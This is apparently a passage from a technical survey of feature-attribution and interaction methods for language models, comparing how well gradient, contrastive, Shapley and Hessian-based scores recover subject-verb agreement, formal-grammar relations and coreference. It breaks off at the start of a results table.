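They applied plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to two kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the QRNN, and to a Transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. In each case they multiplied the gradients by the input. The table shows how often each method passed.

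| Network and method | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradients | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN, plain gradients | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN, SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| QRNN, Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
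| Transformer, plain gradients | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer, Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

For the same LSTM and predictions on Syneval, plain gradients passed in 30% of cases and SmoothGrad in 95%. Each Syneval sentence has one cue and one attractor, so random scores would pass half the time. Plain gradients usually ranked the attractor above the cue, so a researcher who used only plain gradients would conclude that the LSTM's correct answers came mostly from the wrong noun.

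No method was best in every case. SmoothGrad led on all four sets for the Transformer, while Integrated Gradients led on three of the four for the QRNN. On the long CoNLL documents, the best pass rate was 96% for the Transformer, 80% for the LSTM and 74% for the QRNN, although the three networks predicted the right gender about equally often. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through many steps of a recurrent network. If so, the recurrent networks' lower pass rates are due to flawed explanations rather than to how the networks handle gender.

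A high pass rate doesn't mean that the model is good at agreement either. The LSTM chose the correct verb number in only 60% of the Syneval sentences, yet SmoothGrad passed 95% of the time both when the LSTM was right and when it was wrong. Its scores pointed to whichever noun matched the LSTM's choice, which helps diagnose errors but doesn't measure grammatical skill.

### Scores that should stay the same

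Ding and Koehn treated the pass rate as a measure of plausibility. To assess faithfulness, they made changes that should not affect how the model decides and checked whether the scores stayed the same. They measured this with a correlation, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together across the words and 0 means they are unrelated.

To test input consistency, they swapped nouns for others of the same number or gender. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" became "The woman bought the boy a gift because". To test model consistency, they trained a smaller network to imitate the original's outputs (distillation) and compared the two networks' scores.

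Methods with higher pass rates did not always have more consistent scores. For the QRNN on Winobias, SmoothGrad raised the pass rate from 24% to 79%, but input consistency fell from 0.57 to 0.18 when the network chose the female pronoun. For the LSTM on Syneval, it raised the pass rate from 30% to 95%, but consistency fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.48 on correct predictions. For the Transformer, SmoothGrad improved both measures.

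Model consistency was lower still. With SmoothGrad on Winobias, the original LSTM passed in 98% of cases and its distilled copy in 95%, yet the correlation between their scores was only 0.07 when the female pronoun was the prediction. Both models can pass despite this low correlation because the pass rule compares only two nouns, such as "bride" and "son", while the correlation covers every word before the pronoun.

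These checks depend on assumptions that may be false. Distillation trains the small network to give the same outputs, and it may do so by different means. A model may also respond differently to "nun" and "woman", since one is much rarer. Low consistency is therefore a warning about the scores and not proof that they are unfaithful. (Other measures of faithfulness have similar difficulties.)

The distilled networks also show that a test result carries over poorly from one model to another. With Integrated Gradients, the pass rate on Syneval was 80% for the four-layer QRNN and 98% for the smaller, three-layer one. Ding and Koehn therefore advise researchers to test a method on the exact model they want to explain.

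### Passing without finding the subject

The set of cues contains every noun that matches the verb in number, whether or not it is the subject. One PTB example, about investors and firms that speculate in takeover stocks, has eight plural nouns before the verb, but only the last, "investors", is the verb's subject. A method passes if any of the eight scores higher than all the singular nouns.

In an example from Ding and Koehn, the distilled Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The subject is "fact", but all three methods gave the highest cue score to "recovery". They still passed because "recovery" is also singular.

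The model may have used "recovery", which is much closer to the verb, and got the right answer by luck. Or the methods may all have been wrong, which is quite possible because all three are based on gradients, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A researcher could learn more by changing "there was a recovery" to "there were recoveries" and running the model again. If the prediction switched to plural, the model was not relying on "fact" alone.

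Poerner and colleagues would have counted this case as a miss, because they require the subject itself to have the highest score. This stricter rule makes their results better evidence about subjects, but the results come from small networks trained only to predict grammatical number. A pre-trained model has learned to predict all kinds of words, and may have learned other ways to choose the correct verb form.

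### Why "are" and not "is"?

Ding and Koehn replaced the final layer, which isolates grammatical number but also changes the model. The new layer works much like a probe, so it could use information that the original layer does not use to predict a verb.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model predicted one word rather than another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation attributes this prediction mostly to "from", because that word calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" would also fit. The important word is "dog" when we explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when we explain why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

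In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had already explained why a classifier labelled someone a dentist rather than an accountant, or rather than a surgeon. Explaining a language model's choice this way is harder because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Let *t* be the token to explain, *f* the alternative (called the foil), and *q* the model's output for a token given the input *x*. The contrastive gradient for input token *i* is

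*g*\*ᵢ = ∂[*q*(*t* | *x*) − *q*(*f* | *x*)] / ∂*x*ᵢ

This list becomes one score per token in the usual ways, by taking its norm or by multiplying it by the input. The version for erasure, which is occlusion with a zero vector, is

*S*\*ᵢ = [*q*(*t* | *x*) − *q*(*t* | *x* without *i*)] − [*q*(*f* | *x*) − *q*(*f* | *x* without *i*)]

Suppose that erasing "from" lowers the scores for "barking" and "crying" by 4.0 each. The contrastive score for "from" is then 0. If erasing "dog" lowers the score for "barking" by 2.0 and the score for "crying" by 0.5, the contrastive score for "dog" is 1.5. With erasure and gradient times input, the contrastive score is always the ordinary score for *t* minus the ordinary score for *f*. This isn't true of the norm, which has to be computed after the subtraction.

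Yin and Neubig tested these methods on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each type of sentence, they wrote a rule to find the deciding word, the one that determines which sentence is grammatical. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", this is "sketch". They ranked the words by score and took the reciprocal of the deciding word's rank, which is 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. The table gives some average reciprocal ranks for GPT-2, along with the average distance in tokens between the deciding word and the predicted one.

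| Sentence type | Distance | Gradient × input | Contrastive | Erasure | Contrastive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Verb after a regular noun | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Noun right after "this" or "these" | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| The same with an adjective between | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
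| "Himself" or "herself" | 2.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Contrastive gradient times input did much better than the ordinary version on verbs after a distracting noun, where the ordinary version did worse than random scores. It did worse than the ordinary version when the deciding word was right next to the predicted one. This is probably because ordinary scores favour the preceding word whichever prediction is being explained, and in "lifting this mouse" the preceding word is the deciding one. The ordinary version loses this advantage when an adjective comes between the two words. Yin and Neubig found that, for most methods, the gain from contrast grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one.

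The random column is a reason for some caution about the other results. Many BLiMP sentences have only one or two words before the verb, as in "This goose isn't", so random scores reach 0.85 on regular subjects. For verbs after a distracting noun, contrastive erasure was barely better than random, at 0.50 against 0.49. On GPT-Neo, a similar model, it reached 0.54, against 0.46 for random scores.

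Contrast also seems to matter less when a model has few possible outputs. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive and ordinary explanations on four text-classification tasks and found that the two largely agreed. Classifying a text doesn't involve choosing a word's part of speech, tense and meaning all at once, so the subtraction has less to remove.

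### Agreement in later models

All the results so far concern models from 2021 or earlier. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test on newer ones. The researchers used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors between subject and verb, and explained the score for the correct verb form minus the score for the wrong one. They counted only the subject as the right word for an explanation to pick out. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which chose the correct form in 92–97% of cases, and scored explanations only when the model's prediction was correct.

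Three of their methods pass the output score back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the attention weights as fixed, while a variant called AttnLRP also passes the score back through the computation of those weights. ALTI-Logit follows the contributions of the attention layers but doesn't trace those of the other main layers back to individual words. The table shows how often part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens in the smaller model of each pair.

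| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 87% | 69% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| Gradient norm | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random | 8% | 28% | 24% |

AttnLRP was the best method for Llama but third for GPT-2, and the larger models showed the same pattern. The gradient norm tied for the lead on BERT but was close to random on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences, since the models are built from similar parts. They left out Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad because both have settings that a user can't tune without an answer key, so the study doesn't directly compare its methods with the ones that did best for Ding and Koehn.

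A method can also find the subject but give most of the positive score to other words. With AttnLRP on the smaller Llama model, the subject received 39% of the total positive score. The other words may have contributed to the choice of verb form, or their scores may be noise.

An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues counted the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, but long sentences often have several subjects, so some of its answers were wrong. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on the corrected one, so the published result had understated the method's performance. The difference is also mild evidence that GPT-2 was not simply matching the verb to the first subject in the sentence, since the attribution scores fit the verb's own subject better.

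By late 2026, much of the work on agreement looks at a model's internal components instead of its input words. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scores neurons and attention heads in Llama 3.1 on four agreement tasks. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) intervenes on attention heads to find those that affect the verb in several languages.

Researchers still use contrastive scores for input words, mostly on other problems. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied AttnLRP to mistakes by the small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They found a suitable pair of tokens to contrast in only 17–41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. In most of these cases the scores suggested a cause, such as too little weight on "commas" in an instruction not to use any, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained.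 The method is usually easier to apply to grammatical agreement than to other problems, because the foil is obvious.

### When the score matches the grammar

Some papers treat a match with the grammatical answer as evidence of faithfulness. *NormXLogit* (2024) does so with the deciding words in BLiMP, on the grounds that we can strongly expect in advance which word drives the prediction. That expectation is reasonable for a model that is nearly always right, but Jacovi and Goldberg still reject this kind of comparison with a known answer as a test of faithfulness.

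The same assumption appears in work that studies the models themselves. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) measures the attention from the verb's position to each noun in BERT-style models, and takes this as a sign of which noun the model treats as the subject. Attention may well track the subject, but this has to be shown separately for each model, given how much the results above vary.

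Even a faithful score for "keys" would not show how the model used the word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model could have chosen "are" by finding the subject or by matching the verb to the first noun. A sentence such as "Near the keys the cabinet is" would distinguish the two rules, because its first noun is plural and its subject is singular.

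## Can scores for single words show that a model uses relations between words?

Matching a verb to its subject, or a pronoun to a name, involves at least two words. An attribution method returns one number per word, and those numbers can be the same whether the model used the words together or separately. Two toy models with two input words each are enough to prove this.

The joint model outputs 1 only when both words are present. The additive model adds one half for each one present. As before, *v* is the output when only certain words are present.

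| Model | Neither word | Only word 1 | Only word 2 | Both words | Shapley value of each word | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

In the joint model, a word adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is ½. In the additive model it adds ½ either way. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which model produced them. The last column can, because it measures the feature interaction:

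*v*(12) − *v*(1) − *v*(2) + *v*(∅)

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the joint model and 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0 for the additive one.

Occlusion would distinguish these two models, since it gives each word 1 in the joint model and ½ in the additive one. With more words, if the occlusion scores add up to more than the total change in output, some words must interact, but the scores don't show which ones. The basic problem is that a ten-word sentence has 1,024 subsets of words, each with its own output, and ten scores can't hold all that information.

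*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier rates "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, but the rating turns negative when "never" is hidden, so the positive effect comes from the two words together. Methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which could mislead a reader into thinking that the model has learned the wrong meaning for "fails".

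### Networks whose workings are known

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) looked for this kind of failure in real networks. Hao set every weight by hand instead of training the networks, and so knew how they worked. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a to d contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. The string "aacb" qualifies because an a comes before the b.

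Two of Hao's networks solve this task perfectly in different ways. The counter network counts how often each letter has occurred and how many letters have completed one of the four sequences. The automaton network stores only its current state, which it updates with each letter.

In "aacb", the answer depends on the two a's and the b. When Hao applied occlusion to the counter network, both a's scored 0, because hiding either one leaves the other to form "ab". Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and a negative value means that the letters can stand in for each other. On the automaton network, occlusion gave a score to the irrelevant c. Hao replaced hidden letters with zeros, which reset this network, so hiding the c leaves it with only the b.

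Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 strings, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until the string no longer qualified. The table shows the average share of letters removed, which is lower for better methods.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
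| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Plain gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The two networks classify every string in the same way, yet Integrated Gradients gets close to the best possible score on one and close to a random score on the other. The results differ because Integrated Gradients also runs each network on points between zeros and real letters, which are not strings, and the two networks respond differently there. This is consistent with the claim that gradient methods depend only on how a network's output varies with its input.

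Another network predicted the next closing bracket by keeping a stack of the brackets still open. All three gradient methods gave every bracket a score of 0, because the network's internal units were so close to their limits that small changes had no effect. Layer-wise relevance propagation found the matching bracket. These results show that explanation methods can fail, but they don't establish how often, because trained networks may be less extreme than Hao's.

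Only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fully matched Hao's expectations, and only on the task of deciding whether a string has more a's than b's. The solution to that task is a sum in which each a adds a fixed amount and each b subtracts the same amount, so one score per symbol can express it.

### Why transformers don't add up their words

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a simplified transformer can't compute a sum of per-word weights. If an additive model gives the word "perfect" a weight of 1.5, its output is 1.5 for one copy of the word, 3.0 for two and 4.5 for three. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Copies of the same word have the same vector, so their average is the same however many there are. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input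 and gives the same output.

The proof covers models with any number of layers, except those whose output is constant or depends entirely on the first token. It assumes that the model has no positional embeddings, which real transformers use to represent each token's position. With them, a model could in principle distinguish one "perfect" from three, but Leemann and colleagues argue that undoing the averaging for every possible input would take an unrealistically large network.

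They tested this on BERT, a smaller version called DistilBERT, and GPT-2, all with their positional embeddings. They generated short texts from a vocabulary of ten words and chose the labels with a formula that adds up word weights. After training on these texts, the models gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated. Simple networks without attention learned the expected straight line, with some error.

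This result is a limited objection to local explanations, because the theorem is about all sequences up to some length, while a local explanation covers one sentence and its altered copies. A sum of word scores may describe those few inputs well. Shapley values also exist for any function, additive or not. But the user can't assume that removing a word with a score of 0.4 will lower the output by 0.4. SHAP still ranked words usefully on film reviews, where it did as well as the best version of Leemann and colleagues' own method in a test that deletes words in order of their scores.

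Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token *t* a value *v*(*t*) and an importance *s*(*t*), and predicts the output as a weighted average:

*F* = Σ αᵢ *v*(*t*ᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(*s*(*t*ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*t*ⱼ))

SLALOM gives each token two scores, a value and an importance. The value is what the model would output for that token alone, and the importance is how much weight the token gets relative to the others. In one review, "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method. It also ran about five times faster than SHAP with the same number of samples.

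SLALOM still doesn't describe relations between particular words. Its prediction is an average of the words' values, so it can't be higher than the highest value or lower than the lowest. If the model rates "never" and "fails" as negative when each stands alone, SLALOM can't predict a positive rating for "never fails".

### Measuring a joint effect

Interaction methods give a score to a pair or larger group of words. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) compared seven of these methods.

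Group ablation is the simplest. It removes words *i* and *j* together and records how far the output falls:

Γᵢⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i* and *j*)

This takes only one extra run of the model per pair, but it doesn't subtract the effect each word has alone. It gives 1 for both toy models, so a high score may mean that the words interact or just that each is important. Archipelago reverses the procedure. It first finds groups of words with non-additive effects, then measures how much the output rises from the baseline when only one such group is present.

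The Shapley interaction index does subtract the separate effects, and averages the result over all the sets of other words that might be present:

*I*ᵢⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out both words. In a three-word sentence, the index is the average of the interaction with the third word absent and the interaction with it present. The average can hide a relation that depends on context. If a third word turns an interaction of 1 into −1, the index is 0. The Shapley-Taylor index uses different weights so that the scores for single words and pairs together add up to the total change in output. Calculating either index exactly requires the output for all 2ⁿ subsets.

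The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, ∂²*f*/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ. Each entry measures how much a small change in one input alters the effect of a small change in another. If two words contribute independently, their entry is zero. Jumelet and Zuidema square the entries, which removes their signs, and also test a version that multiplies the Hessian by the input. The method needs no baseline, but the entries, like the plain gradient, can vanish when the model is very sure of its answer.

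Integrated Hessians address this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. In the earlier example, the rule 3*a* − 1.5*b* + 0.5*ab* described how the score for "are" over "is" depended on "keys" (*a*) and "cabinet" (*b*). Integrated Gradients gives "keys" a score of 3*a* + 0.25*ab*, which is 3.25 when both words are fully present. Applying the method again to that score attributes 0.125 of it to "cabinet". Starting with "cabinet" gives another 0.125. Together, these make up half of the joint effect of 0.5, and the method counts the other half towards the words' own effects.

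The methods therefore measure different quantities, even when every calculation is exact. The derivative-based rows of this table use *ab* as the joint model and (*a* + *b*)/2 as the additive model.

| Method | Joint model | Additive model | "keys" and "cabinet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second derivative, not squared | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
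| Integrated Hessians, one direction | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

An interaction also depends on which output the user explains. Suppose "keys" adds 3.0 to the raw score and "cabinet" adds −1.5, whatever else is present. The interaction is then zero. If "are" and "is" are the only options, converting the scores to probabilities gives 0.82 with both nouns, 0.95 with only "keys", 0.18 with only "cabinet" and 0.50 with neither. The interaction is now about 0.18, although the model only adds the two contributions. A researcher who works with probabilities can find relations that come entirely from this conversion.

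### Recovering a known grammar

To test the methods, Jumelet and Zuidema needed models that certainly depend on relations between symbols. They generated strings from a simple artificial grammar, corrupted copies of them with a small change, and trained networks to tell the two apart. They kept only networks that reached 100% accuracy on the training and test strings. They reasoned that a model can reach this accuracy only by using the rules of the grammar, so a faithful method should find the symbols those rules connect.

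The networks were small LSTMs with one layer and 20 hidden units. Jumelet and Zuidema report similar results for transformers. They measured success with the Average Relative Rank. For each symbol in a rule, they ranked its interactions with the other symbols from weakest (0) to strongest, divided the correct partner's rank by the highest possible rank, and averaged the results. A score of 1 means that the correct partner always had the strongest interaction, and random interactions score about 0.5.

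Strings in the identity-rule language have up to 20 symbols, and the first two must be the same, so "aabcb" is well formed and "cabcb" is not. The only relevant pair is the first two symbols, but no method with an all-zero baseline found it every time. Scores for these methods ranged from 0.30 for Archipelago to 0.83 for the Shapley-Taylor index. The plain Hessian, which uses no baseline, reached 0.93.

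Real strings worked better as baselines. When Jumelet and Zuidema averaged over well-formed strings, group ablation, both Shapley indices and Integrated Hessians all scored 1.00, while Archipelago scored 0.24. With spoiled strings, both Shapley indices still scored 1.00 and Archipelago rose to 1.00, but group ablation fell to 0.53 and Integrated Hessians to 0.31.

The Dyck-2 language consists of strings of properly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])()". To find a bracket's partner, a reader has to track every bracket opened and closed in between. Jumelet and Zuidema took 15,000 strings and made each one invalid by changing one bracket to any other. The table shows the Average Relative Rank for five of their baselines. "Random symbols" are replacements drawn without regard to the rest of the string, and "fitting symbols" are replacements that occur with the remaining symbols in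 real strings.

| Method | Zeros | Swapped brackets | Well-formed strings | Random symbols | Fitting symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.822 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.881 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | not tested | not tested |
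| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | not tested | not tested |

The Hessian, with no baseline, scored 0.413, so it did worse than random here after doing well on the identity rule.

The swapped-brackets baseline replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa. It works so well because changing both members of a matching pair keeps the string well formed, while changing only one does not. Suppose the model outputs 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise. With the rest of the string unchanged, the interaction of a matching pair is then 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But only someone who already knows the grammar could design this baseline, and Jumelet and Zuidema note that its equivalent for English is unclear. Fitting symbols need less prior knowledge and did nearly as well with the Shapley indices.

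On a third language, made of palindromes, the zero baseline again scored close to chance or below it, at 0.36 to 0.51. Group ablation and the Shapley indices scored 0.92 to 0.98 with a baseline that swapped symbols but preserved the palindrome, and 0.999 or more with well-formed strings. So the best baseline differed between two quite similar artificial tasks.

The argument from perfect accuracy is sound for the identity rule, since a model must compare the first two symbols to get every string right. It does not fully hold for the brackets, because changing one bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type. A model could therefore detect every spoiled string by counting, without matching any pairs. The scores of 1.000 suggest that the LSTM did more than count. In "()()", a model that only counted would also treat the first and last brackets as a pair,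 and its scores would be less clear-cut. But this inference uses the explanation as evidence about the model, while the experiment was designed to judge the explanation against the model.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, fine-tuned on CoLA, a collection of English sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. A parser produced a dependency tree for each sentence, linking each word to its parent, the word it grammatically depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". A method scored well if each word interacted most strongly with its parent.

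They used only sentences of at most 14 tokens in which no word was split into pieces. This left about 60% of the validation sentences. The length limit made it feasible to compute exact Shapley indices, since 14 tokens have 16,384 subsets. The full Hessian was still too large to compute. RoBERTa's smaller version represents each token with 768 numbers, so the Hessian for a 14-token sentence would contain about 116 million second derivatives.

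| Method | Zeros | Padding tokens | Random words | Words drawn jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | not tested | not tested |

Group ablation with padding tokens gave the best result, 0.757. Zeros, which had done badly on the formal languages, were the best baseline for both Shapley indices. Scores fell as sentences got longer, partly because a longer sentence has more words that could outrank the parent. For group ablation with padding, the correlation between score and sentence length was −0.38.

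Jumelet and Zuidema also tested whether RoBERTa was more likely to call a sentence acceptable when its interactions matched the tree. The correlation was 0.14, which they take to mean that the structure they extracted only partly drives the model's judgement. This correlation is hard to interpret, because unacceptable sentences are harder to parse, so some of their trees may be wrong.

Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations for the lower scores on English. The results on formal languages may not predict how well a method works on a large language model. Or they may predict it correctly, and RoBERTa uses grammatical dependencies less than one might expect. The experiment can't show which is right, because nobody knows independently which words RoBERTa combines. Jumelet and Zuidema call the general difficulty the attribution generalisation problem, meaning that a method that is faithful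 on a small model with known rules isn't guaranteed to be faithful on a large one. Hao's results suggest that the problem is wider, since Integrated Gradients failed to carry over between two small networks that solved the same task.

The English scores may also have a simpler cause. Group ablation's 0.757 is weak evidence of a relation because the method doesn't subtract each word's separate effect, and parents are often verbs and nouns that matter on their own. The Shapley index does subtract these effects, so its 0.746 is better evidence. But many words are right next to their parents, and neighbouring words may interact just because they are close.

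Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, measured interactions between pairs of words in BERT and GPT-2 on Wikipedia sentences of up to 50 tokens. To save time, they removed each word alone and then both together, leaving the rest of the sentence in place, instead of averaging over all subsets. Interactions were weaker when the two words were further apart and when they were further from the predicted word, so the researchers then compared only pairs at equal distances. In every group with a statistically significant correlation, words separated by fewer grammatical links interacted more strongly.

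They also found that words in a fixed expression such as "break a leg" often interacted more strongly than the average pair. We would expect this if the model treats the expression as a unit, since its meaning can't be worked out from the meanings of its words. Both findings are based on probabilities, so some of the interaction could come from the conversion described above. The findings are also correlations across many pairs, so they don't show that a model used grammar for any one prediction.

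### Longer inputs and larger models

Exact interaction scores are impractical to compute for most real texts. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier methods at about 20 inputs, and their own method, SPEX, handles about 1,000. SPEX assumes that only a few groups of words have a large effect. To identify those groups, it runs the model on carefully chosen masked versions of the text and uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy channels.

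SPEX describes the model's output with Fourier coefficients, one for each group *T*:

*F*(*T*) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *f*(*S*)

The sum runs over every set of words *S*. For a two-word input, the coefficient of the pair is one quarter of the interaction defined earlier, so it is ¼ for the joint toy model and 0 for the additive one. SPEX looks for the large coefficients without calculating all the others.

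Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" in 92.1% of attempts. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the original problem instead of the changed one. The interaction supports this idea better than the separate scores do, though it comes from a single prompt.

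Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five words in a text with 100 inputs. Their method needs about a tenth as many. It runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains decision trees to imitate the outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. This works because when several words have a strong joint effect, smaller groups of those words usually have one too. In 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the expected smaller groups were among the strongest effects.

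On four datasets, including two question-answering sets with 8-billion-parameter Llama models, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15 to 25% better than an additive formula fitted to the same data. This is a clear gain, but the additive formula still captured most of what ProxySPEX did. Leemann and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because a transformer that cannot add up words in general may still respond roughly additively to changes in one particular text.

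The assumption about smaller groups can fail for the kind of relation a linguist might want to find. With the swapped-brackets baseline, a string is well formed if both members of a pair are changed or neither is. If we consider only that pair, each bracket has a Fourier coefficient of 0 and the pair has a coefficient of ½. Neither bracket has an effect of its own that would help the trees find the pair's effect, so ProxySPEX could miss it.

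*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also imitates the model with trees, but calculates the trees' interactions much faster and can then correct for the differences between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions more accurately than ProxySPEX and an older regression method, and it can handle inputs with thousands of features. For groups of up to *k* words in a text of *n* words, the correction should have many more than *n*ᵏ⁻¹ runs of the model, which means far more than 10,000 for groups of up to three words in a 100-word text. With fewer runs, the correction can add more error than it removes, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

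Second derivatives also take a long time to compute for long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses them to improve scores for single tokens in models that generate text. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds and lowered the result on a word-removal test from 0.58 to 0.54. Windows are risky for studying grammar or reference, because the method can't measure the interaction between a pronoun and its antecedent if they never appear in the same window.

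## What happened when explanations were used to test coreference and comparison?

Comparing two dates and working out who "he" refers to both depend on relations between words, often in different sentences, so scores for single words are weak evidence of either skill. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore used two kinds of explanation. They edited questions and passages so that the right answer changed, and separately checked whether attribution scores picked out the words a careful reader would need. The edits gave fairly clear results, at least for comparison, but the attribution scores were harder to interpret because Integrated Gradients and occlusion gave conflicting explanations of the same models.

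### The expected steps and the models

The researchers first defined how a reader should reach the answer. To decide whether *Blind Shaft* or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* came out earlier, a reader has to recognize that the question requires comparing dates, find the two release years, and choose the film with the earlier one. To name the person who had an aunt in Auschwitz, a reader has to find the sentence about the aunt, work out whose aunt she was, and give that person's name. The experiments focus on the date comparison in the first example and on working out the reference in the second.

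The coreference questions came from a dataset that *Quoref* (2019) presents as a test of coreference resolution. The comparison questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of questions that require combining several facts. For most of the comparison tests, the models received only the sentences containing the necessary facts.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BERT (small, medium, base and large) and RoBERTa-large. They measured performance with the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. RoBERTa-large scored 92 on comparison and 82 on coreference, and BERT-small scored 71 and 51.

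### Answers to the edited questions

The table shows the F1 scores before and after the researchers swapped the comparison words and edited the 100 coreference passages.

| Model | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
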